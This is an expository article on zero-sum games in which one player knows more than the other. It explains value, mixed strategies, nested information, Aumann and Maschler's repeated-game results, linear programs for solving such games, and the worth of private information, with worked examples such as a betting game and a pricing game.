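# Zero-sum games in which one player knows more than the other: finding the value and the optimal play

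## What it means for one player to know more

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Such a game has asymmetric information when one player knows something about the payoffs or the position that the other does not, such as the future value of an asset or the number of missiles a country holds. The better-informed player can profit by acting on this knowledge, but the opponent sees the action and may infer the knowledge from it. The opponent has to learn from these actions without falling for a bluff. Game theorists have studied this conflict since the 1960s, and for large classes of games they can compute how much the knowledge is worth and how each side should play.

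### Payoffs, mixed strategies and value

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers, called the payoff matrix. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time. Player 2 then pays player 1 the number where the row and column meet, so player 1 wants it to be large and player 2 wants it to be small.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

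A player who settles on one choice does badly if the opponent finds out. Player 1's safest row is Bottom, which guarantees at least 1, and player 2's safest column is Right, which limits the loss to 2. Mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, close the gap between these guarantees. If player 1 plays Top with probability 1/4, the average payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/2 against Left and 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 2 = 3/2 against Right. If player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose the column, the average payoff is 3/2 against either row. Player 1 can therefore guarantee 3/2 on average, and player 2 can guarantee losing no more than that.

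John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the two numbers always meet in this way. Write G(i, j) for the payoff at row i and column j, x for player 1's probabilities over rows and y for player 2's over columns. If each player has finitely many choices, then

max over x of min over y of Σ x(i) y(j) G(i, j) = min over y of max over x of Σ x(i) y(j) G(i, j).

The common number is the value of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it whatever the opponent does is a security strategy. The encyclopedia survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the value as a fair entry fee, the amount player 1 should pay player 2 for the right to play. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy. Player 1 could announce the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 in advance and still average 3/2, as long as the result of the random draw stays secret until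 player 2 has moved.

### States, priors and beliefs

Now suppose there are several possible matrices, and the state determines which one applies. Chance, called "nature" in game theory, draws the state with probabilities that both players know, called the prior. The informed player, player 1 unless stated otherwise, learns the state. The uninformed player, player 2, knows the prior and all the matrices but not which one applies.

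Game theory became a systematic subject with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, according to John Harsanyi's Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*. But a player who does not know the opponent's payoffs has to guess what the opponent will do, while the opponent guesses at that guess, and so on without end. Game theorists thought this difficulty insurmountable until Harsanyi published three articles on it in the late 1960s, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. In his solution, as *John C. Harsanyi* (Arrow, 2001) explains, each player is one of a finite number of types, and everyone knows the joint probabilities of the types. A strategy names an action for every type the player might be. This gives an ordinary game with a longer list of strategies, so the minimax theorem still applies in the zero-sum case. When only player 1 has private information,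 player 1 has one type for each state and player 2 has just one type.

In the standard model, both players see each other's actions after every round, but nobody announces the payoff. Seeing the payoffs would often let player 2 deduce the state. Renault gives the example of traders who bargain over an asset whose final worth becomes known only at the end.

What player 2 can learn, then, comes from player 1's actions. The belief is the probability that player 2 gives each state after seeing the play, and Bayes' rule computes it. Suppose there are two states, a and b, with prior 1/2 each. Suppose also that player 1 always plays Top in state a and tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom in state b. When player 2 sees Top, the probability of state a becomes

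(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

After Bottom, player 2's belief that the state is a is 0, because player 1 never plays Bottom in state a. Player 1 plays Top with probability 3/4, so the average belief is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, which is the prior. The average belief always equals the prior, however player 1 plays. If player 1 uses the same probabilities in both states, the belief does not change, and the play is called non-revealing.

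The accuracy of player 2's belief depends on how well player 2 knows player 1's strategy. If player 1 had been playing Top only in state a, the same action would have proved that the state was a. When calculating what player 1 can guarantee, we can assume that player 2 knows the strategy, because a guarantee must hold even against an opponent who does. In actual play, player 2 may not know it, and if player 1 departs from the expected strategy, the computed belief can be badly wrong.

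### Nested information

A player's signal is everything that player has observed so far, including past actions. Information is nested when player 2's signal is a function of player 1's, s₂ = f(s₁), for some rule f that player 1 knows. Player 1 can then always work out what player 2 has seen, but player 2 cannot do the reverse. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) states the condition in terms of sets, with player 2's information at each moment contained in player 1's. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (Renault, 2008) requires slightly more, that player 1 can deduce both player 2's signal and the current state.

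Suppose nature rolls a die, player 1 sees the number, and player 2 learns only whether it is even. Player 1 knows everything player 2 knows, so the information is nested. Now suppose player 2 has a faulty camera that misreads the die one time in ten, and player 1 does not see the picture. Player 1 still knows the state but no longer knows what player 2 believes about it, so the information is not nested. Checking that player 1 knows the state is therefore not enough to establish nesting. Kartik and Nayyar allow player 2's observations to be noisy, but their model keeps the information nested by giving player 1 a copy of each one.

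Player 1 can know everything player 2 knows, and more, without knowing the state. *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games* (Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel, 2013) gives an example with two equally likely states. Both players see a public signal, and player 1 also sees a private one. After the public signal, player 2 assigns the first state probability 3/4 or 1/4. After both signals, player 1 assigns it probability 1, 1/2 or 0, and so may still be unsure of the state.

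Their own definition of "more informed" is looser than nesting. It requires that player 1 would learn nothing new about the state from player 2's observations, and that player 1 can compute player 2's beliefs. If player 2 secretly tosses a coin unrelated to the state, strict nesting fails because player 1 doesn't know how it landed. Player 1 still counts as more informed under the looser definition, which seems right, since player 2 learns nothing useful from the coin.

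Nested information differs from two other arrangements. Under symmetric information, both players have the same signal, even if neither knows the state. Kartik and Nayyar note that a solver can then treat the shared information like a position on a board and solve the game one round at a time, working backwards. With private information on both sides, as in poker, each player sees something the other cannot work out, so each must hide their own information while trying to learn the other's. Under nested information, only player 1 has anything to hide, and player 2 tries to learn it. In the most common version in the literature, player 1 observes the state exactly and both players see all actions; *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) lists six papers that use it.

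Player 2 does not know the state but knows that player 1 knows more. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, contrasts this with models of unawareness, in which a player cannot conceive of a better-informed opponent. Under nested information, the less-informed player's beliefs are correct but less detailed than the other player's.

### Game 2

Game 2, a small example by the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, shows how much these arrangements matter. It has two states, a and b, each with prior probability 1/2. In state a the payoff is 1 only at Top-Left, and in state b it is 1 only at Bottom-Right.

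| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

**If both players know the state,** player 2 plays Right in state a and Left in state b, and never pays anything. The payoffs are never negative, so player 1 cannot get less than 0, and the value is 0. The value would still be 0 if only player 2 knew the state, because player 2's strategy does not depend on what player 1 knows.

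When neither player knows the state, both face the average of the two matrices, which pays 1/2 at Top-Left, 1/2 at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, the average payoff is x/2 against Left and (1 − x)/2 against Right. The smaller of the two is largest at x = 1/2, where both equal 1/4, so player 1 can guarantee 1/4. Player 2 can likewise hold the payoff to 1/4 by playing each column with probability 1/2, so the value is 1/4.

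**Only player 1 knows the state, and the players play one round.** Player 1 plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b. If player 2 plays Left with probability q, player 1 gets q on average in state a and 1 − q in state b. Each state has probability 1/2, so the overall average is 1/2 whatever q is. Player 1 cannot do better, because no row gives more than q in state a or more than 1 − q in state b. The value is 1/2.

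In a single round, knowing the state raises the game's value to player 1 from 1/4 to 1/2. Player 2 sees player 1's row too late to respond to it.

### Why the advantage fades over many rounds

Suppose the players repeat Game 2 many times, with the state drawn once at the start and shown only to player 1. If player 1 plays as in the single round, player 2 learns the state from the first action, and player 1 gets nothing from the second round on. Player 1's total is then 1/2, or 0.05 a round over ten rounds. If player 1 instead ignores the state and tosses a coin between the rows every round, player 2 learns nothing about the state and player 1 averages 1/4 a round, or 2.5 in total over ten rounds. The two plans give the same total over two rounds, and ignoring the state is better over three or more.

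Using the information only partly has the same problem. Suppose that in the first round player 1 plays the "right" row, Top in state a and Bottom in state b, with probability 0.6. This guarantees 0.3 for that round, 0.05 more than the coin. But player 2's belief in state a then moves to 0.6 or 0.4. If player 1 ignores the state from then on, the best guarantee at either belief is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 a round. This is 0.01 less than the coin guarantees, so five more rounds cancel the first-round gain.

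Over many rounds the informed player gets 1/4 a round in Game 2, the same as if neither player knew the state. If the last round is known, player 1 can gain a little by saving the knowledge for it, but over a long game this adds almost nothing per round. *Aumann and Game Theory* (Sorin, 2023) gives the general result, Aumann and Maschler's theorem that the value of the long game is the concavification of the value of the one-shot non-revealing game. Complete concealment is optimal in Game 2 but not in many other games, and Sorin notes that in some the informed player does best to reveal part of the knowledge. When Hart asked for the big insight of this work in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2006), Aumann warned that any short summary misleads, then answered that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

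In the early 1960s Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn founded a consulting firm, Mathematica, which in 1964 began work for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. Harsanyi, Aumann and Maschler all worked on the project, and Richard Stearns joined a little later. Aumann told Hart that he and Maschler noticed that the negotiations resembled a repeated game, and that what the United States proposed in one round might tell the Soviet side something about the American arsenal. They combined repetition with incomplete information in a series of reports between 1966 and 1968. The reports circulated mainly as bootlegged mimeograph copies until MIT Press published them in 1995.

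The Geneva problem was not nested, since neither side knew how many weapons the other held. In a foreword excerpted in *Repeated Games, by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin, Shmuel Zamir* (2015), Aumann explains that such a game may have no value when it is repeated infinitely, because each side would rather wait until the other has used its information and loses nothing by waiting. This mutual waiting cannot arise when only one player has a secret, and Aumann and Maschler found a full solution for that case.

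## Writing the game down and solving a single round

A modeller has to fix the rules of a game with one informed player before solving it. Small changes in what each player sees can change the value a great deal. Renault defines such a game by its players, states, actions, payoffs, prior, and a rule for the signal each player receives after every round.

1. What are the states, and what is the prior? Two situations need separate states only if they lead to different payoffs. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, describe a hand of stud poker in which player 1 shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 and player 2 shows a pair of kings. Player 1's hidden card could be almost anything, but player 1 wins only with a 4 or a 9, so two states are enough. The prior is harder to fix, because both players must agree on it. After three rounds of betting, Ferguson and Ferguson remark, it would be "truly remarkable"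 if they did.

2. Who sees which signal? Player 1 may have only a clue to the state. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, handle this by treating each possible clue as a state of its own, with payoffs averaged over the true states that the clue leaves open. Suppose that in Game 2, where state a pays 1 only at Top-Left and state b only at Bottom-Right, player 1 gets a tip that is right 80% of the time. After the tip "a", Top-Left is worth 0.8 and Bottom-Right 0.2, and after the tip "b" it is the other way round. The value of this new game is 0.4, compared with 1/2 when player 1 knows the state and 1/4 when neither player does.

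3. Who moves first, and does the other player see the move? If player 2 could see the row in Game 2 before choosing a column, player 2 would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left and never pay anything. The value would drop from 1/2 to 0.

4. Do the players observe actions and payoffs? In a single round with simultaneous moves this makes no difference, because nobody moves afterwards. It matters once the round repeats, since the payoffs could then give away the state.

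5. Is the information nested? In the stud hand, player 2 also has a hidden card. If it is a 9, player 1 is less likely to hold one, and player 1 does not know this. Strictly speaking the information is not nested, and Ferguson and Ferguson extend their model to cover the case.

### Two linear programs for a simultaneous round

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. Standard software solves large ones quickly. When both players move at once and only player 1 knows the state, each player can find their security strategy by solving one linear program.

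Write p_k for the prior probability of state k and G_k(i, j) for the payoff in that state at row i and column j. Player 1 chooses x_k(i), the probability of playing row i in state k, and solves:

maximise v, subject to

Σ_k Σ_i p_k x_k(i) G_k(i, j) ≥ v for every column j,

Σ_i x_k(i) = 1 for every state k, with no x_k(i) negative.

The left side of the first constraint is the average payoff against column j, over the states and player 1's random choices. Player 2 cannot tell the states apart and must use the same column probabilities in all of them, so a single number v is enough to describe what player 1 can guarantee.

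Player 2 chooses y(j), the probability of column j, and solves:

minimise Σ_k p_k w_k, subject to

Σ_j y(j) G_k(i, j) ≤ w_k for every state k and every row i,

Σ_j y(j) = 1, with no y(j) negative.

Here w_k is an upper bound on what player 1 can get in state k against y. Each state needs its own bound because player 1 knows the state and will pick the best row for it. Player 1's expected payoff is then at most the average of these bounds, weighted by the prior.

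If player 1 uses any x that satisfies the first program and player 2 uses any y that satisfies the second, the average payoff is at least v and at most Σ_k p_k w_k, so v cannot exceed Σ_k p_k w_k. The two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal, and this common number is the value of the game. In *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, Ponssard and Sorin derive both programs in a more general form that allows player 2 to have a private signal too, as long as it is independent of player 1's.

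The programs also save a lot of work. With five rows and ten states, Player 1 has 5¹⁰ ways of assigning a row to each state, almost 9.8 million. The ordinary payoff matrix needs a line for each, while Player 1's program has only 51 unknowns.

In Game 2, let p be the prior probability of state a. Against Left, player 1 collects only by playing Top in state a, so the first constraint is p x_a(Top) ≥ v. Against Right, it is (1 − p) x_b(Bottom) ≥ v. Always playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b maximises both left sides, so v is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If player 2 plays Left with probability q, player 1 can get at most q in state a and 1 − q in state b, so player 2 minimises pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Left is optimal when p is below 1/2 and Right when p is above 1/2, which again gives the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 1/2, every q gives 1/2, so every q is optimal.

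At p = 1/4 the value is 1/4, and player 1 also has more than one optimal strategy. Player 1 must still play Top in state a, but in state b can play Bottom with any probability of at least 1/3.

### A betting game

In the next example player 2 sees player 1's action before replying. The pot holds 1. Player 1 has a winning hand or a losing hand, each with probability 1/2, and only player 1 knows which. Player 1 can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1. After a bet, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 as well, and then the better hand takes everything. Player 1's payoff is the money collected minus the bet:

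| | Check | Bet, player 2 folds | Bet, player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning hand** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Losing hand** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With a winning hand, player 1 should bet, since this earns at least as much as checking. With a losing hand, suppose player 1 bluffs with probability β. If player 2 always folds to a bet, player 1 averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × β. If player 2 always calls, player 1 averages 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × β. The first average rises with β and the second falls, so player 1's guarantee is largest where they are equal, at β = 1/2. Both averages are then 0.75.

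Suppose player 2 calls with probability c. A winning hand that bets earns 1 + c. A losing hand earns 1 − 2c by bluffing and 0 by checking, so the most it can earn is the larger of the two. Raising c up to 1/2 helps player 2, because the extra calls save more against bluffs than they lose against winning hands. Raising c beyond 1/2 hurts player 2, because player 1 stops bluffing and the extra calls only lose more to winning hands. At c = 1/2, winning and losing hands earn at most 1.5 and 0, which average to 0.75. The value is therefore 0.75, with player 1 bluffing with half of the losing hands and player 2 calling half the time.

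If both players knew the hand, player 2 would fold against a winning hand and call every bluff. Player 1 would get the pot with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one, for an average of 0.5. Being the only one who knows the hand is therefore worth 0.25 to player 1, a quarter of the pot.

Player 2's belief about player 1's hand explains why player 2 cannot do better. Player 1 bets with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the probability of a winning hand is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 after a bet and 0 after a check. At a belief of 2/3, a call loses 1 two times in three and gains 2 one time in three, so player 2 breaks even on average, the same as by folding. Choosing bets and checks to move the belief this way is an example of splitting.

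*A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) gives the linear programs for games of this form. Player 2 now needs a separate mixture for each action of player 1, and the single v in player 1's program becomes one v_i for each action i. Player 1 maximises the sum of the v_i, subject to Σ_k p_k x_k(i) G_k(i, j) ≥ v_i for every action i and reply j. In the betting game, the optimal v_i is 0 for checking and 0.75 for betting.

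Ferguson and Ferguson solve the game for any bet and any prior. With a pot of 1 and a bet of S, player 2 calls with probability 1/(1 + S), and player 1 makes S/(1 + S) bluffs for every bet with a winning hand. A poker lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare has the same two formulas. At a prior of 1/2 they give:

| Bet | Share of losing hands that bluff | Share of bets that player 2 calls | Belief in a winning hand after a bet | Value |
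|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 0.83 |

Larger bets are worth more to player 1. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler that player 1 may as well always bet the maximum. They warn against letting the size of the bet depend on the hand, since player 2 could then infer the hand from the bet.

Player 2's probability of calling does not depend on the prior until the prior of a winning hand is high enough. With a bet of 1, once that prior reaches 2/3, player 1 should bet every hand and player 2 should fold every time, so the value is the whole pot.

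### Why the value is concave in the prior

Let V(p) be the value when player 1 knows the state and player 2 has only the prior p. This function is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes above the graph. For any fixed strategy of player 2, the ceilings w_k do not depend on the prior, so the expected ceiling Σ_k p_k w_k is linear in the prior. V(p) is the lowest expected ceiling among all of player 2's strategies, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

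In the betting game, let p be the prior probability that player 1 has a winning hand. Player 2 loses 1.5p on average by calling half the time, and 1 by always folding. The value of the game is the smaller of these two losses, which is 1.5p when p is at most 2/3 and 1 when p is larger.

Ponssard and Sorin prove the same result from player 1's side, and their proof has the advantage of producing a strategy. They replace x_k(i) with the joint probability α_k(i) = p_k x_k(i), the chance that the state is k and player 1 plays i. The prior then appears only in the constraint that the α_k(i) for each state k add up to p_k. If two plans satisfy the constraints at two different priors, a weighted average of the plans satisfies them at the same weighted average of the priors, and it guarantees the same weighted average of the payoffs.

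The prior of 1/2 in the betting game is a mixture of this kind, with weight 1/4 on a prior of 0 and weight 3/4 on a prior of 2/3. Player 1 always checks at a prior of 0 and gets nothing, and always bets at a prior of 2/3 and gets 1. In the mixed plan, the joint probabilities are 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for betting a winning hand, 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for betting a losing one and 1/4 for checking a losing one. So player 1 bluffs with half of the losing hands, as before, and the guarantee is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

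The argument fails when neither player knows the state, because player 1 can no longer base actions on it. The value of that game, called the non-revealing value u(p), can be concave or convex. In the betting game, u(1/2) is 1/2, while the straight line from p = 0 to p = 1 gives 0.75 at that point. Ponssard and Zamir, in *Zero-sum sequential games with incomplete information*, proved that when the informed player moves first, as here, the value is the concavification of u for any number of rounds.

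Ponssard and Sorin also show that V(p) consists of finitely many straight pieces, so finding its corners is enough to determine the value at every prior. If player 2 also has private information, the value is concave in player 1's prior and convex in player 2's. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) extends this result to games whose state changes over time.

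### What extra information is worth

Extra information never hurts a player in a zero-sum game if the other player's information stays the same. The player can ignore it and use the old security strategy, which guarantees the old value even if the opponent knows about the new information and plays differently because of it.

In games that are not zero-sum, a player has no such protection. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) repeats an example by Bassan and colleagues in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the opposite of the first player's guess, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and each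 gets $2. The information makes both players worse off, which is impossible in a zero-sum game because one player's loss is the other's gain.

Giving both players the same information can hurt one of them in a zero-sum game. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, use a game with two equally likely states. The first pays 1 only at Top-Left, and the second pays 1 at both Top-Left and Bottom-Right. The value is 1/3 if neither player knows the state and 1/2 if only player 1 knows it. If both know it, the value is 1/4, so player 1 does worse than when neither knows.

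A business example comes from Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*. Firm 1 sets a low or a high price for a new product, and firm 2 sees it and sets its own. The market is good or bad with equal probability, and the two firms' profits always add up to 9 in a good market and 6 in a bad one. Since prices affect only how the firms share the total, the zero-sum methods apply. Firm 1's profits are:

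| Firm 1's price | Good market: firm 2 low | Good market: firm 2 high | Bad market: firm 2 low | Bad market: firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **High** | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

If neither firm knows the market, firm 1 can expect 3.5. A published market study would be worth nothing to firm 1, because it would get 5 in a good market and 2 in a bad one, which still averages 3.5. A private study is worth about 0.55, even though firm 2 knows that firm 1 has bought it. To get this gain, firm 1 has to partly hide what it knows by setting the low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. Firm 2 then believes the market is bad with probability 1/5 after a low price and 3/4 after a high price. In both cases, firm 2 is indifferent between its own two prices.

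The values of the four games, at equal priors, are:

| Game | Neither knows the state | Both know it | Only player 1 knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Betting game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lehrer and Rosenberg's game | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ponssard's pricing game | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.05 |

Garbling a signal means passing it through a source of random error, like the faulty camera that misreads a die. Take two arrangements of who knows what, A and B. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel state a theorem by the economist Marcin Pęski that A is at least as good as B for player 1 in every zero-sum game exactly when some garbling of player 1's signal in A and some garbling of player 2's signal in B make the two arrangements identical. The "if" direction is easy to prove. Garbling player 1's signal in A cannot raise the value, and garbling player 2's signal in B cannot lower it, so if the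 results are identical, A's value is at least B's. The converse is harder. Pęski proved it for finitely many signals, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend it to continuous ones.

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) show in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, changing what the players know can move the value by at most 2(1 − m), where m is the prior probability of the most likely state. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the limit is 1 − m, which is 0.1 if one state has probability 0.9 and 1/2 if there are two equally likely states. Game 2 reaches the limit of 1/2, since its value is 1/2 when only player 1 knows the state and 0 when only player 2 does.

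They also show that if the players' signals are independent given the state, the largest gain over all games that a signal can bring player 1 does not fall when player 2 becomes better informed. The gain can fall in a particular game. In Game 2, for example, learning the state is worth 1/4 to player 1 if player 2 does not know it, and nothing if player 2 does.

Beyond this there is little regularity. Suppose player 1 can learn which of several groups the state belongs to, and someone lists a value for every way of forming the groups. In their paper on one-round games, Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that if the listed values never fall as the groups get finer, some game has exactly these values. The first half of a secret may be worth nothing and the second half a great deal, or the reverse, so a modeller cannot assume that information has diminishing returns.

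### Errors and how they appear in the numbers

Solving each state's game separately and averaging the values gives the value of the game in which both players know the state. That value is 0 in Game 2, where the correct answer is 0.5, and 0.5 in the betting game, where the correct answer is 0.75. The error shows up in player 2's strategy, which has a different mixture for each state even though player 2 cannot tell the states apart. Player 1's strategy is also wrong in the betting game, because it bets only with winning hands. An opponent who noticed would fold to every bet, and player 1 would average 0.5.

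The opposite mistake is to average the payoff matrices first and then solve the result, which assumes that player 1 does not know the state either. This gives a value of 0.25 in Game 2 and 0.5 in the betting game. The sign of this mistake is that player 1 plays the same way in every state.

Player 2 can also go wrong by minimising the largest ceiling instead of the average of the ceilings weighted by the prior. In the betting game, the largest ceiling comes from a winning hand, and player 2 minimises it by always folding. Player 1 can then win the whole pot every time by betting every hand, and player 2 loses 0.25 more than necessary. In Game 2 with a prior of 1/4 on state a, a player 2 who makes this mistake plays each column with probability 1/2 and loses 1/2 on average, when playing Left would lose only 1/4. A sign of the mistake is that player 2's mixture is the same for every prior.

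"Bluff half the time" means bluffing with half of the losing hands, which makes one bet in three a bluff. If player 1 bluffs with every losing hand, half of the bets are bluffs, and player 2's belief that player 1 has a winning hand stays at 1/2 after a bet instead of rising to 2/3. Player 2 then gains 0.5 on average from each call, and player 1's average payoff drops to 0.5.

The formulas for the betting game also hold only for some priors. At a prior of 0.8, the formula for player 1 gives a bluffing probability of 2, which is impossible and means that player 1 should always bluff. The error in player 2's formula is less obvious because it still gives a possible calling probability, 1/2. Calling half the time loses 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average, while always folding loses 1.

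Some disagreements about a game's value come only from how the payoffs are counted. Ferguson and Ferguson subtract the half of the pot that player 1 put in, so their formula gives 0.25 for this game. Adding back that 0.5 gives 0.75.

A solver can check a strategy by computing the opponent's best reply to it. In the betting game, player 1 guarantees a payoff of 0.5 by betting only winning hands, and player 2 limits that payoff to at most 1 by always folding. The value must lie between 0.5 and 1, and the gap proves that at least one of these strategies is not optimal. Because the value is concave in the prior, a solver with values for several priors can also check them against each other. If a program reports values of 0, 0.5 and 1 at priors of 0, 1/2 and 2/3, the 0.5 is too low, because the line between the other two points passes through 0.75 at a prior of 1/2.

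## How much the informed player should reveal in a long game

When the players repeat a round many times with the state fixed, player 1 has to decide how much to let the state influence their own actions. Each player cares about the average payoff over the whole game. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the value of this game is cav u(p), the concavification of the non-revealing value u, evaluated at the prior p. Player 1 can secure that amount with the following procedure.

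1. For each belief p, average the payoff matrices of the states with weights p and solve the resulting ordinary game. Its value is u(p).
2. Find cav u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two states a single number describes the belief, and cav u follows the line of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u.
3. Compare the two functions at the prior. If they are equal there, player 1 can ignore the state for the whole game. If cav u is higher, the prior lies under a straight piece of string, and the ends of that piece are the beliefs to aim for.
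4. Work out how often to aim for each belief in each state, using the formula below.
5. Draw one of the target beliefs at random with those probabilities. Then, in every round, play the mixture of rows that is optimal in the averaged game at that belief.

### Splitting a belief

Step 4 relies on the splitting lemma. Suppose the prior is a weighted average of some other beliefs, p = Σ_s λ_s p_s, where the weights λ_s are positive and add up to 1. Player 1 prepares one plan of play for each belief p_s, and in state k chooses plan s with probability

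x_k(s) = λ_s p_s(k) / p(k).

By the lemma, player 1 then chooses plan s with overall probability λ_s, and anyone who learns which plan was chosen will hold the belief p_s.

For each state k, the numbers λ_s p_s(k) add up to p(k), so the probabilities x_k(s) add up to 1. The probability that the state is k and player 1 chooses plan s is p(k) x_k(s) = λ_s p_s(k). Summing over the states gives the total probability of plan s, which is λ_s because the entries of p_s add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state k given plan s is then λ_s p_s(k) / λ_s = p_s(k).

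Player 1 can therefore move player 2's belief to any set of points that average back to the prior.

### Three games

Aumann and Maschler's Game 1 has two states, each with prior probability 1/2.

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's payoff here is never above 0, and playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b guarantees 0. These actions reveal the state, but player 2 cannot use that information. The procedure gives the same answer. Let p be the probability of state a. The averaged matrix has −(1 − p) at Top-Left, −p at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere. Player 1 does best by playing Top with probability p, which gives −p(1 − p) against either column. The graph of u therefore lies below 0 between its ends, and the string runs straight across at 0. The string's ends are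 at the beliefs 0 and 1, so player 1 should reveal everything.

Game 2 pays 1 at Top-Left in state a and at Bottom-Right in state b. The signs are reversed, so u(p) = p(1 − p). This function is already concave, so it equals its concave envelope at every p, and player 1 should reveal nothing.

Game 3 falls between the two. Its states also have prior probability 1/2 each.

| | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
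|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 fully reveals the state, player 2 can play Middle in state a and Left in state b, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 in the long run. Complete concealment is no better, because at a belief of 1/2 player 2 can play Right, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 0 across the two states whichever row he plays.

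At belief p, player 2 loses an average of 4p by playing Left and 4(1 − p) by playing Middle, whichever row player 1 chooses. With Right, player 2 loses 4p − 2 against Top and 2 − 4p against Bottom. Player 1 picks the row that is better against Right, so u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It equals 0 at p = 0, rises to 1 at 1/4, drops to 0 at 1/2, rises to 1 at 3/4 and returns to 0 at p = 1. The graph looks like the letter M, and the string stretched over it joins the two peaks with a flat line at height 1.

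The prior of 1/2 lies midway between the peaks, so each gets weight 1/2. Let the plan for belief 3/4 be "Top for ever" and the plan for belief 1/4 be "Bottom for ever". The formula gives the probability of choosing Top:

- in state a, (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4;
- in state b, (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/4.

After seeing Top, player 2 believes the state is a with probability 3/4, and the average losses from Left, Middle and Right are 3, 1 and 1. After Bottom, the probability is 1/4 and the average losses are 1, 3 and 1. Player 2 has learned something about the state, but too little to choose safely between Left and Middle, so player 1 averages at least 1 a round for as long as the game lasts.

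Player 1's probabilities depend on the prior, but the target beliefs stay the same. At a prior of 0.4 on state a, the belief 3/4 must have weight 0.3, since 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.4. Player 1 then chooses "Top for ever" with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56 in state a and 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 in state b. The value is still 1, whereas Player 1 could guarantee only u(0.4) = 0.4 by ignoring the state.

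Player 1 must hold this lottery only once. Suppose that at the prior of 1/2 player 1 mistakenly repeats it every round, playing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. Every Top triples the odds of state a, and every Bottom divides them by three. Player 1 still guarantees 1 in each of the first two rounds, so the mistake shows up only from the third round, when the guarantee falls to 0.625. It then keeps falling towards 0 as player 2 becomes sure of the state.

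The procedure also fails if player 2 can see the payoffs. In Game 3 player 2 would then play Left once, see either 4 or 0, and pay nothing from then on.

This table gives the values of the three games at a prior of 1/2. The first three columns are long-run averages per round.

| Game | Both know the state | Neither knows it | Only player 1 knows it | Only player 1 knows it, single round | Use of the knowledge in a long game |
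|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | full |
| Game 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | none |
| Game 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | partial |

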